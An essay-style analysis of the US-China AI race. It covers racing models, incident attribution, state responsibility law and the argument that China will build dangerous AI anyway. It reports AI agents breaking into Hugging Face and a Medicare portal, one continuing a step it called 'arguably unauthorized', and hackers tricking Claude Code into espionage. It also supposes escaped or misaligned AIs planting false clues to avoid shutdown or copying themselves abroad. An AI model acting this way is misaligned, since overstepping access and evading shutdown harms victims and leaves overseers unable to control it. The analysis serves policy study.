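Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.6. Overtaking is worth almost 0.6 to the second team, because that is its chance of success, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So the second team would cut its precautions, and the leader must cut its own to stay in front.

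The teams stop cutting safety when the leader's safety level reaches 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own level below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to cut further. The leader wins with a 40% chance of disaster. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

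The leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is enmity. This supports the lead-time argument, since a lead of 0.6 would allow complete safety in the example. But halving enmity would raise safety as much as doubling the lead. If enmity instead rose from 0.5 to 1, the original lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

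Enmity matters so much because it determines how much danger a team will accept to stop a rival. Suppose a rival is about to build an AI with a 90% chance of success. A team with an enmity of 0.1 values that prospect at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it would prefer to build its own AI only if the chance of disaster were below 19%. A team with an enmity of 0.9 values it at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so it would accept a chance of disaster of up to 91%. Someone who thinks Chinese success would be nearly as bad as extinction is in the second team's position, and so is a Chinese official who thinks the same about American success.

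Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. In the second case, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is *se*ε/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

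With μ set to 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Higher enmity makes a disaster more likely in every column. Adding teams usually does too, but it can have the opposite effect when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

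Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. With that knowledge, a weak team can see that it needs to gamble, or two evenly matched teams can see how close they are. This might favour secrecy between America and China, but secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that could lower enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

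The model can't show whether a real leader would slow down. Its teams gain nothing from winning by a wide margin, so the leader always uses its whole lead for safety. A real company might use its lead to gain market share, and a real government might use it to develop weapons. The percentages also depend on invented units, so they are not estimates of the actual risk.

In the model, a company's lead is its distance from the nearest competitor, whichever country that competitor is in. Suppose an American company is 0.6 ahead of the best Chinese company, with an enmity of 1 between them, but only 0.05 ahead of another American company, with an enmity of 0.5 (the original model uses the same enmity for every pair). Competition with the Chinese company alone would allow a safety level of 0.6, but competition with the other American company allows only 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The chance of disaster is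 then 90%, despite the large national lead. If the two American companies agreed not to undercut each other's precautions, it could fall to 40%. Amodei's second step is meant to produce such agreements, but he says some would be legally difficult without the government's support.

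## Deciding which country an AI system comes from and who answers for its harm

Comparing American and Chinese AI is useful only if people can tell which is which. That is usually easy when one company trains a model, keeps it private and runs it in its own data centre. It gets harder when people copy, modify and rent out models, because one system can then have ties to several countries.

### What "a Chinese AI" can mean

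Someone who calls an AI Chinese could mean that its developer is based in China, that its weights or the outputs it learned from came from there, that a Chinese person or company operates it, that it runs on Chinese servers, or that the Chinese government gives it orders.

Under these meanings, the same system can come from different countries, as in this invented case. A company in Hangzhou builds a model partly by distilling an American one and publishes the weights. A Brazilian company downloads them, fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing requests, and runs it as an agent on rented servers in Frankfurt. Without being told to, the agent breaks into a Canadian hospital's network and shuts it down.

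| Meaning of origin | Country | What investigators could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's home | China | Find out how the developer trained and tested the original model |
| Source of the training outputs | United States | Check whether the American model behaves the same way |
| Home of the company that modified and operates it | Brazil | Find out what task the agent had and who removed its refusals |
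| Location of the servers | Germany | Switch the agent off and seize the logs |
| Government giving the orders | None | |

A newspaper could fairly call this system Chinese, though a Chinese official could reasonably reply that it learned from an American model and that a Brazilian company removed its safeguards. The hospital needs someone in Germany to switch off the servers that night, and neither answer would help with that.

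Because the weights are public, investigators could later find out where the fault came from by giving the same task to the original model and the modified one. If the original attacked outside networks in 1% of runs and the modified version did so in 30%, the Brazilian company's changes would be the main cause. If both did so in 30%, the fault was already in the model released from Hangzhou.

The developer's home country is the best single definition of a model's origin when judging how carefully the company trained and tested it. It is much less useful for judging what happens to a copy that someone outside the company has modified. The choice of definition matters less for the systems that worry people most. A company that built a superintelligence would probably keep it in its own data centres at first, so the developer, operator and servers might all be in one country.

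When an AI system is misused, the country directing the misuse is often not the country where the system was developed. Business Standard reports that Google caught people linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran trying to use its Gemini model for hacking and espionage. Cruz's phrase "American killer robots" presumably doesn't cover an American model used by North Korea.

### How long it took to trace three attacks

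OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that the company had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, because the main model involved was an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing internally.

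According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to its agents' activity. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. In that admission, covered in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that OpenAI did not say how long its agents had had access. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in.

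Hugging Face, a New York company, first tried to study the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. The Stack reports that it then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own hardware. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the Chinese model helped Hugging Face end the attack two days after detecting it. In this case, the victim used a Chinese model to defend itself against an American AI.

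The Australian case took much longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

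OpenAI said it spent the weeks between finding the incident and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). That may explain some of the delay, but it doesn't explain why the company used a public tip-off address to tell a government about a break-in. Australia was slow too, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says investigators will also ask why the government's own systems missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records.

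In the third case, people directed the AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers tricked the company's Claude Code tool into attacking about 30 organisations. The attacks succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating and banning accounts. On 13 November it announced "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002.

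| Case | Event | Who identified the source | Time from event to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days, plus one more before it told the victim |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 54 days, plus at least 29 more before it told Australia |
| GTG-1002 | Start date not public | Anthropic, publicly on 13 November 2025 | Unknown; about two months from detection to public attribution |

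Anthropic's attribution is the hardest to check. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that the company did not explain how it identified the hackers. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, objected to "accusations made without evidence". Security specialists also complained, including a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, who said Anthropic had given defenders no technical clue or "attribution hint". MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, more cautiously calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor.

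Anthropic can see account records that outsiders can't, and publishing them might help hackers avoid detection. But it also campaigns for tighter controls on China's access to AI, so readers have good reason to want independent evidence. Its conclusion is plausible, but nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed it.

In all three cases, the developer traced the attack because its models ran on systems it could monitor. If the GTG-1002 hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have had logs to search. A dishonest developer could also have kept quiet. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it disclosed the attack, and Australia had not noticed its breach after 83 days. There may be other incidents that nobody has traced because no company came forward.

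### What a victim could do to the company

Australia has set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Jose and Thomas that governments should think about enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones for AI.

Existing laws may not fit harm caused by AI agents well. Under Australia's main offence of unauthorised computer access, prosecutors must show that the accused intended the access and knew they had no permission. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the Medicare breach. Knowledge is harder to settle, because during the Hugging Face attack one agent described its next step as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, and courts have not yet decided whether a company legally knows what its agent writes.

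A negligence lawsuit would be easier, since the victim would only have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. In the invented case, the Canadian hospital would have its strongest claim against the Brazilian company, which removed the refusals and ran the agent. The Hangzhou company could reply that it published a model with safeguards, and the American company that it never agreed to let anyone copy its answers. It is a separate question whether a developer is morally excused because somebody else would have built the same system.

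### When a government answers for a company

A country is not automatically responsible for what its companies do. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. Under these rules, a country is responsible for an act only if the act counts as its own and breaks one of its international obligations.

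Article 4 makes a state responsible for its organs, such as ministries, armies and police forces. Under Article 7, it is responsible even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. Article 8 covers private people and groups whose conduct a state instructs, directs or controls.

The standard for control is high. In the 1980s the United States trained, armed and paid the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that this support broke international law, but it did not hold Washington responsible for the Contras' own atrocities. That would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. By this standard, funding an AI company or owning shares in it does not by itself make a government responsible for everything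 the company's models do. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, but this general duty does not show that the government instructed a company to carry out a particular attack, such as one on a hospital.

If GTG-1002's members are Chinese intelligence officers, their conduct counts as China's under Article 4. If they are contractors, Article 8 applies, and an accuser would have to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled the operation. Claude's American origin would not make the United States responsible in either case. Even if the conduct counts as China's, China may not have broken international law, which has no general ban on espionage.

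The Medicare breach happened during a company's own test, and there is no sign that the US government ordered it. The government could be responsible if an AI escaped from a military laboratory, because the armed forces are an organ of the state. Under Article 7, disobedience would be a weak excuse if a soldier had done the damage, though no international court has decided whether the same reasoning applies to software. If the government took over any company that came close to superintelligence, as some people expect, it would therefore be more directly answerable for an escape.

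Under Article 11, a government can also become responsible for someone else's act by later adopting it as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, apparently without government orders. Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the ICJ ruled that it had become an act of the Iranian state. Something similar could happen if an escaped AI broke into a rival's military network and the AI's home government quietly collected the secrets and let the intrusion continue instead of reporting it.

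Under the duty of due diligence, a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights, so it can sometimes be responsible when private actors cause harm. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. A victim of an AI attack might likewise have a claim against a government that knew about the danger and did nothing, even if nobody could prove who had launched the attack.

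This duty of due diligence requires only reasonable efforts. The US government could hardly have stopped the Medicare breach in June, because OpenAI itself had not noticed it. The government would have more trouble claiming ignorance if a similar breach happened next year. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding for cyberattacks or only a voluntary norm, and the United States has doubted that it is binding.

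When a duty depends on knowledge, a government that never asks its AI companies about incidents can more easily say that it didn't know. The ICJ limited this excuse in the Albanian case by inferring knowledge from the circumstances. It is uncertain whether judges would do the same for a secret training run.

These rules are the same for China and the United States, and equally hard to enforce against either. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so an injured country usually couldn't sue either one there unless the defendant consented or a treaty gave the court power over the dispute. Both can also veto UN Security Council resolutions.

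### How an escaped AI could start a war

A government under attack may have to decide how to respond before it knows who is responsible. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test during a crisis over Taiwan and disables part of China's power grid. Chinese investigators trace the attack to an American model on American servers, and Beijing demands an explanation. Washington asks the companies, which all deny involvement because none has noticed the escape. Beijing concludes that Washington is lying and shuts down an American power grid in return, which looks to Washington like an unprovoked attack.

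The false denial is the most realistic part of this example. If someone had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked Hugging Face, its leaders could have sincerely said no. A hotline between the two governments would not have helped until the person answering knew about the attack.

People have made this kind of mistake before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into computers at several American military bases. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. The confusion did little harm, partly because the intruders had not disabled anything and investigators had time to finish.

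Attackers can also plant misleading evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code meant to point to North Korea. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. A misaligned AI might leave similar false clues if that helped it avoid a shutdown. Rendall and colleagues warn that third parties could use AI to deceive on a large scale, which could make leaders more likely to miscalculate when they have little time to assess huge amounts of AI-generated data. They add that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems, and so overestimate its chances in a war.

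Escapes also make familiar evidence less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that governments order ten attacks a year on foreign power grids, and an escaped agent makes one more that looks the same. A victim who always blames a government will be right ten times out of eleven. If escaped agents make ten such attacks a year, the same victim will be right only half the time. Officials used to the first situation could be badly overconfident in the second.

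Still, most cyberattacks don't lead to war. Governments have usually answered them with sanctions, criminal charges or cyberattacks of their own, often months later. The risk of war is greatest when an attack kills many people, or when it disables the systems that warn of a nuclear launch and leaders fear that missiles will follow. If an AI system escaped by accident, both sides could also find it easier to avoid war, since a government can accept an apology for an accident more easily than it can ignore a deliberate attack.

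But a government that had ordered an attack could make the same apology. To be believed, an innocent government would have to show investigators the agent's logs and instructions, and perhaps its weights. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. It is hard to imagine the US or Chinese government giving the other's investigators that much access to its most advanced model.

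American companies' greater openness could help clear up a false accusation, but only if Chinese officials trusted what those companies said. Chinese companies disclose less, so Americans might suspect that an accident was an attack by Beijing.

### When an answer comes too late

Governments deter attacks by convincing rivals that they will identify and punish whoever is responsible. This can work on a state considering an attack. It would not work on a misaligned AI unless the AI had something to lose and expected that people could take it away. Fear of blame could still make developers more careful.

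For the largest disasters, even that effect is limited by what a company can pay. If a court valued each life at $10 million, roughly the usual figure in American cost-benefit analysis, the damages for 100 million deaths would be $1,000 trillion, or about eight times the world's annual output. A company worth $1 trillion could pay 0.1% of that. Its owners would lose the same amount whether their AI killed 100,000 people or 100 million, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller harms, but no insurer could cover one this large. Fines for near misses make more sense, because a company can pay them and a government can collect them before a disaster happens.

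After extinction, nobody would be left to try or punish those responsible. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not stop a superintelligence determined to resist them, so they would have to stop the system before it became superintelligent. At that earlier stage, finding the system quickly would be much more useful than establishing which state was legally responsible for it. Even the nine days OpenAI needed in July could be too long, and California's reporting deadline wouldn't help because it runs only from when the developer discovers the incident.

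If the AI copied itself, knowing the original developer's country would also be less useful. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence could send its own code to foreign governments, with instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. If three governments ran it, people would have to shut it down in three more countries, and each government would have a reason to deny having a copy.

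Attribution is more useful in a slower disaster. If someone used an AI to design a pathogen that took weeks to spread, finding the model and its logs within a few days might help doctors work out what the pathogen was. Attribution is also useful after an incident that people survive. Once OpenAI knew that its research model had driven the attack on Hugging Face, it quarantined the model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. If nobody had traced the attack, the company might have kept using the model.

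## The argument that China will build it if America does not

After OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face, it could lock away its own model, but it had no power over models in Hangzhou or Beijing. Supporters of a race make the same point about any American pause. If Americans hold back, they say, Chinese developers will build the dangerous system anyway. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

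1. China will build dangerous AI whatever America does.
2. China will build it about as soon as America would.
3. The Chinese system will be at least as dangerous as an American one.
4. American restraint would not change China's conduct.

The conclusion is that America adds no risk by building such a system itself.

The argument that China will build the system if America does not assumes less than the usual argument for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list what the usual argument assumes: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate the world, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some rival is racing or soon will be. Someone who argues that China will build it anyway need not believe that anybody can win the race, only that holding back would achieve nothing.

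The equal-risk claim supports the premise that a Chinese system would be at least as dangerous as an American one, but it removes the safety reason for wanting America to win. If the claim is true, the argument shows at most that an American project would not add to the danger, which is no reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one. To justify the spending, a supporter of racing needs evidence that a Chinese system would be more dangerous, or that America would gain something else by having its own.

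### What a second project adds

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because an American project would not stop the Chinese one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each project has an independent 10% chance of producing a system that escapes and kills everyone. Adding an American project to the Chinese one would then raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

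An American system would add no risk if it stopped the Chinese one, for example by helping Washington shut down Beijing's project. It would also add none if the two projects were bound to fail or succeed together. People who believe the equal-risk claim have reason to take that possibility seriously, because their claim rests partly on the similarity of the two countries' methods. If both countries used a training method with the same fatal flaw, the Chinese project alone would be enough to kill everyone, and an American project could only bring the date forward. But the projects would probably not match that closely, and one company's monitoring might catch an escape that another's missed.

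An American project would also leave less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a race that doubles the speed of AI progress. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they know less when the dangerous generation arrives. Tests are less useful in a race too, because finding that a model is unsafe helps only if its developer can stop.

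Defenders of racing can fairly reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, as Amodei does about a pause in 2023. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of the work is political. Legislatures have to pass laws, and governments have to agree on how to avoid a preventive war. A better model doesn't speed up either very much.

### What China is trying to build

Chinese companies will almost certainly keep improving their AI, but it is much less certain that, whatever America does, they will build a system able to kill or overpower humanity.

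At a press conference in early December 2026, China's industry ministry said it would concentrate on technologies including high-performance chips and basic algorithms. It also wants to encourage research on brain-inspired AI and on world models, which predict how an environment will behave. Much of the event was about factories. More than 30% of large industrial companies already use AI, and Chinese developers have produced over 400 humanoid robot models. Xi's speeches stress sharing. In July he offered to help developing countries with AI and said that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

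None of this is a plan to build superintelligence, but it doesn't rule one out. A company could also build a dangerous system without an order from the government. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said since 2023 that his company is trying to build AGI.

Rendall and colleagues find that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat America to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly reported in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies published many of their best models.

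Some of that evidence is dated, because both countries tightened their controls on AI technology in late 2026. At the Hong Kong forum where Gao Wen called development "paramount", the panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Outsiders would also struggle to tell a secret Chinese project from no project at all. The claim that China will build dangerous AI anyway is therefore more plausible than it was in 2025, but still far from established. Gao himself wanted restrictions on the kind of AI this argument is about, systems that could rewrite their own goals.

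The same argument can be made about anyone else who might build the system. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. They warn of the unilateralist's curse: when many groups can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one decides for everybody. If ten groups each had a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that their system was safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 40%. Having so many groups makes it more likely that somebody eventually builds the system, but it doesn't show that this would happen soon, since most of those programmes have far less computing power than the leading American companies.

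### How soon, and how dangerous

The premise about timing is the weakest of the four. In the example with a dangerous American system due in month 24 and China six months behind, an American stop delayed the danger by two to 18 months. China would build the system "about as soon" if its spies stole the American model, or if it sped up so much that the delay hardly mattered.

The premise about danger is harder to judge. Chinese companies disclose less than the leading American ones and do less to prevent misuse, but nobody has measured whether they would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence. There is therefore too little evidence to be confident that a Chinese system would be more dangerous, and it would be reasonable to assume that it would be about as dangerous as an American one.

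### How Beijing hears calls to slow down

Chinese commentators think Americans want to slow AI down because China is catching up. Qi quotes several on Amodei's September proposal. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, expected no company to slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called talk of runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Another researcher, Zhou Mi, said Americans assume other countries would treat them the way Americans would treat other countries. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke said that evidence and the market should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests.

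This is good evidence that American appeals alone won't slow China down, but weaker evidence about what would happen if America stopped. Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see his proposal as a plan to keep China behind. A pause that made American companies lose their lead would be harder to see that way.

Ma's prediction has already partly failed, if the companies are telling the truth. According to Free Press Journal, Amodei and Altman both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. The speakers in Hong Kong were still not persuaded. But outsiders can't easily check how much either company slowed down, and American chip rules were getting stricter at the same time. Nobody has yet tested whether American restraint changes China's conduct.

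Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that China would be less likely to race if the United States stopped, for two reasons. An American race gives Chinese leaders reason to think they must race too or risk being dominated, so ending it would remove some of their motive. A government that isn't racing also has more ways to influence its rival, such as offering an agreement. If they are right, people who say China will race anyway could help make it happen. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

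### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Under the White House's timetable, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

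Two months later, its status was unclear. According to Free Press Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handle the subject for the two governments, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Gong, who supports the channel for reporting incidents, said the two countries still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report.

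Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes his summary, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out.

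Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report from the day of the meeting, in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations. But that same day he told the assembled leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone control or stifle superintelligence.

The military agreement is some evidence that China will accept a limit when America accepts it too. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had also agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither commitment stops anyone from building a superintelligence, and keeping humans in charge of missile launches is a much smaller sacrifice for both countries than giving up a technology they think could determine the course of the century. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with the AI competition, in which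 he wanted American companies to keep their lead. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Does it matter who would have done it instead?

If China really would build the system anyway, American developers might claim that they did nothing wrong by building it first. Philosophers have debated this kind of excuse for decades.

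In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague offers him a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams objected to the utilitarian view that George should obviously accept. He thought people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, not only for how the world turns out.

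Some people who worry about AI but work for AI companies think they are in a similar position, because someone less careful would do the work if they left. But George's laboratory has only one vacancy, so he keeps the zealot out by taking the job. An American company that builds a superintelligence does not prevent a Chinese company from building one too.

Derek Parfit imagined a different case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act makes no difference by itself.

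His case fits the AI race well, because a Chinese official could also argue that China adds no risk, since America will build the system anyway. If this argument excused both governments, they could together kill everyone on Earth without either having done anything wrong.

Someone who cares only about results may think that blame is irrelevant and that what matters is the difference a person makes. In a 2014 paper on replaceability and career choice, William MacAskill argued that people who take jobs in harmful industries may do little extra harm if others would have filled those jobs, and can do a lot of good with the salary. This reasoning excuses American developers only if their project makes no difference. If it brings the disaster forward by a year, or adds another chance of one happening, they are responsible for that difference even on MacAskill's account.

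### Three games

The two governments could avoid a catastrophe if neither built the system, just as Parfit's gunmen could have saved the man if both had held their fire. Whether one government should hold back when it's unsure about the other depends on how it ranks four outcomes. The table gives a country's payoffs in three possible games. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Shared-disaster game |
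|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The country races alone | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The country holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country would most like to race alone, because it expects to dominate its rival. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives a country 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing gives it 1 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

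In the assurance game, racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its system or fail to dominate anyone. A country then does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so the country should hold back if *q* is above one half. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same structure, but the benefit of mutual restraint is so large that a country should hold back if *q* is above one in nine.

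Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs until it becomes an assurance game. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because of the risk of catastrophe, and from 4 to 3 for a country that races alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. They raise it from 3 to 5 when both hold back, because cooperation would make AI safer and might make war less likely. They say that only the order of the numbers matters. Each change is a judgement that a supporter of racing could dispute.

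Their argument also does not rule out that China will race whatever happens. In their final version, a country facing a rival that is certain to race gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. They take no position on what the country should do in that case, since they doubt that any rival is certain to race. Their case against racing therefore depends on American restraint having some effect on China, and under the four-premise argument it has none.

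### When holding back is best even if China races

In the shared-disaster game, a country does better by holding back, whether or not its rival does. It gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1 if the rival also holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races.

These payoffs follow if a disaster would harm both countries equally and a second racer makes a disaster more likely. Suppose that a future without a disaster is worth 3 to both countries, whoever builds the AI, and a disaster is worth 0. Suppose also that one racer causes a disaster two times in three, and two racers always cause one. If nobody races, both countries get 3. If one races, both get 3 × 1/3 = 1, including the country that held back. If both race, both get 0. Holding back is still best when the risks are lower. For example, if the chance of disaster is 10% with one racer and 19% with two, the payoffs are 3, 2.7 and 2.43.

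But this assumes that neither country cares who wins. Suppose instead that a country values winning safely at *W* and losing to a safe rival at *L*. Each project has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster. If both race and neither project fails, each country wins half the time. When the rival is certain to race:

- Holding back is worth (1 − *p*)*L*, because only the rival's project has to avoid disaster.
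- Racing is worth (1 − *p*)² × (*W* + *L*)/2, because both projects have to avoid it.

Holding back is better if *L*/*W* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). The required value of losing falls quickly as the danger rises:

| Chance that each project causes a disaster | How good losing must be, compared with winning, to justify holding back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% |

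Suppose someone values a Chinese-led future at 60 and an American-led one at 100, as in the earlier break-even calculation. If China is racing, they should want America to hold back when each project's risk of catastrophe is above 25%. If America were sure to win any race in which neither project caused a catastrophe, that threshold would rise to 40%. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should want America to hold back even if they thought Chinese rule would be terrible.

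The result also depends on the two projects failing independently. If they would always fail or succeed together, a second racer would add no danger, and a country that wanted to win should race. People who think American and Chinese AI are equally dangerous because both countries use the same methods therefore have a somewhat weaker case for holding back alone than they may think. The case would be stronger if each country cut its precautions because the other was racing, since two projects would then carry more than twice the risk of one.

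Governments act on what they believe the payoffs are. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Those officials would race even if the real payoffs were those of the shared-disaster game.

### How China could exploit a pause

There is a good case that China would take advantage of American restraint. Its companies are only about seven months behind, and they could keep copying American methods until they caught up. Employees and reporters would notice if an American company broke a pause, but a Chinese project could continue in secret because China has no free press to expose it. Chinese officials openly reject a slowdown, and Chinese companies have a poor record of keeping their Seoul safety commitments. According to Qi, Amodei told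 CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

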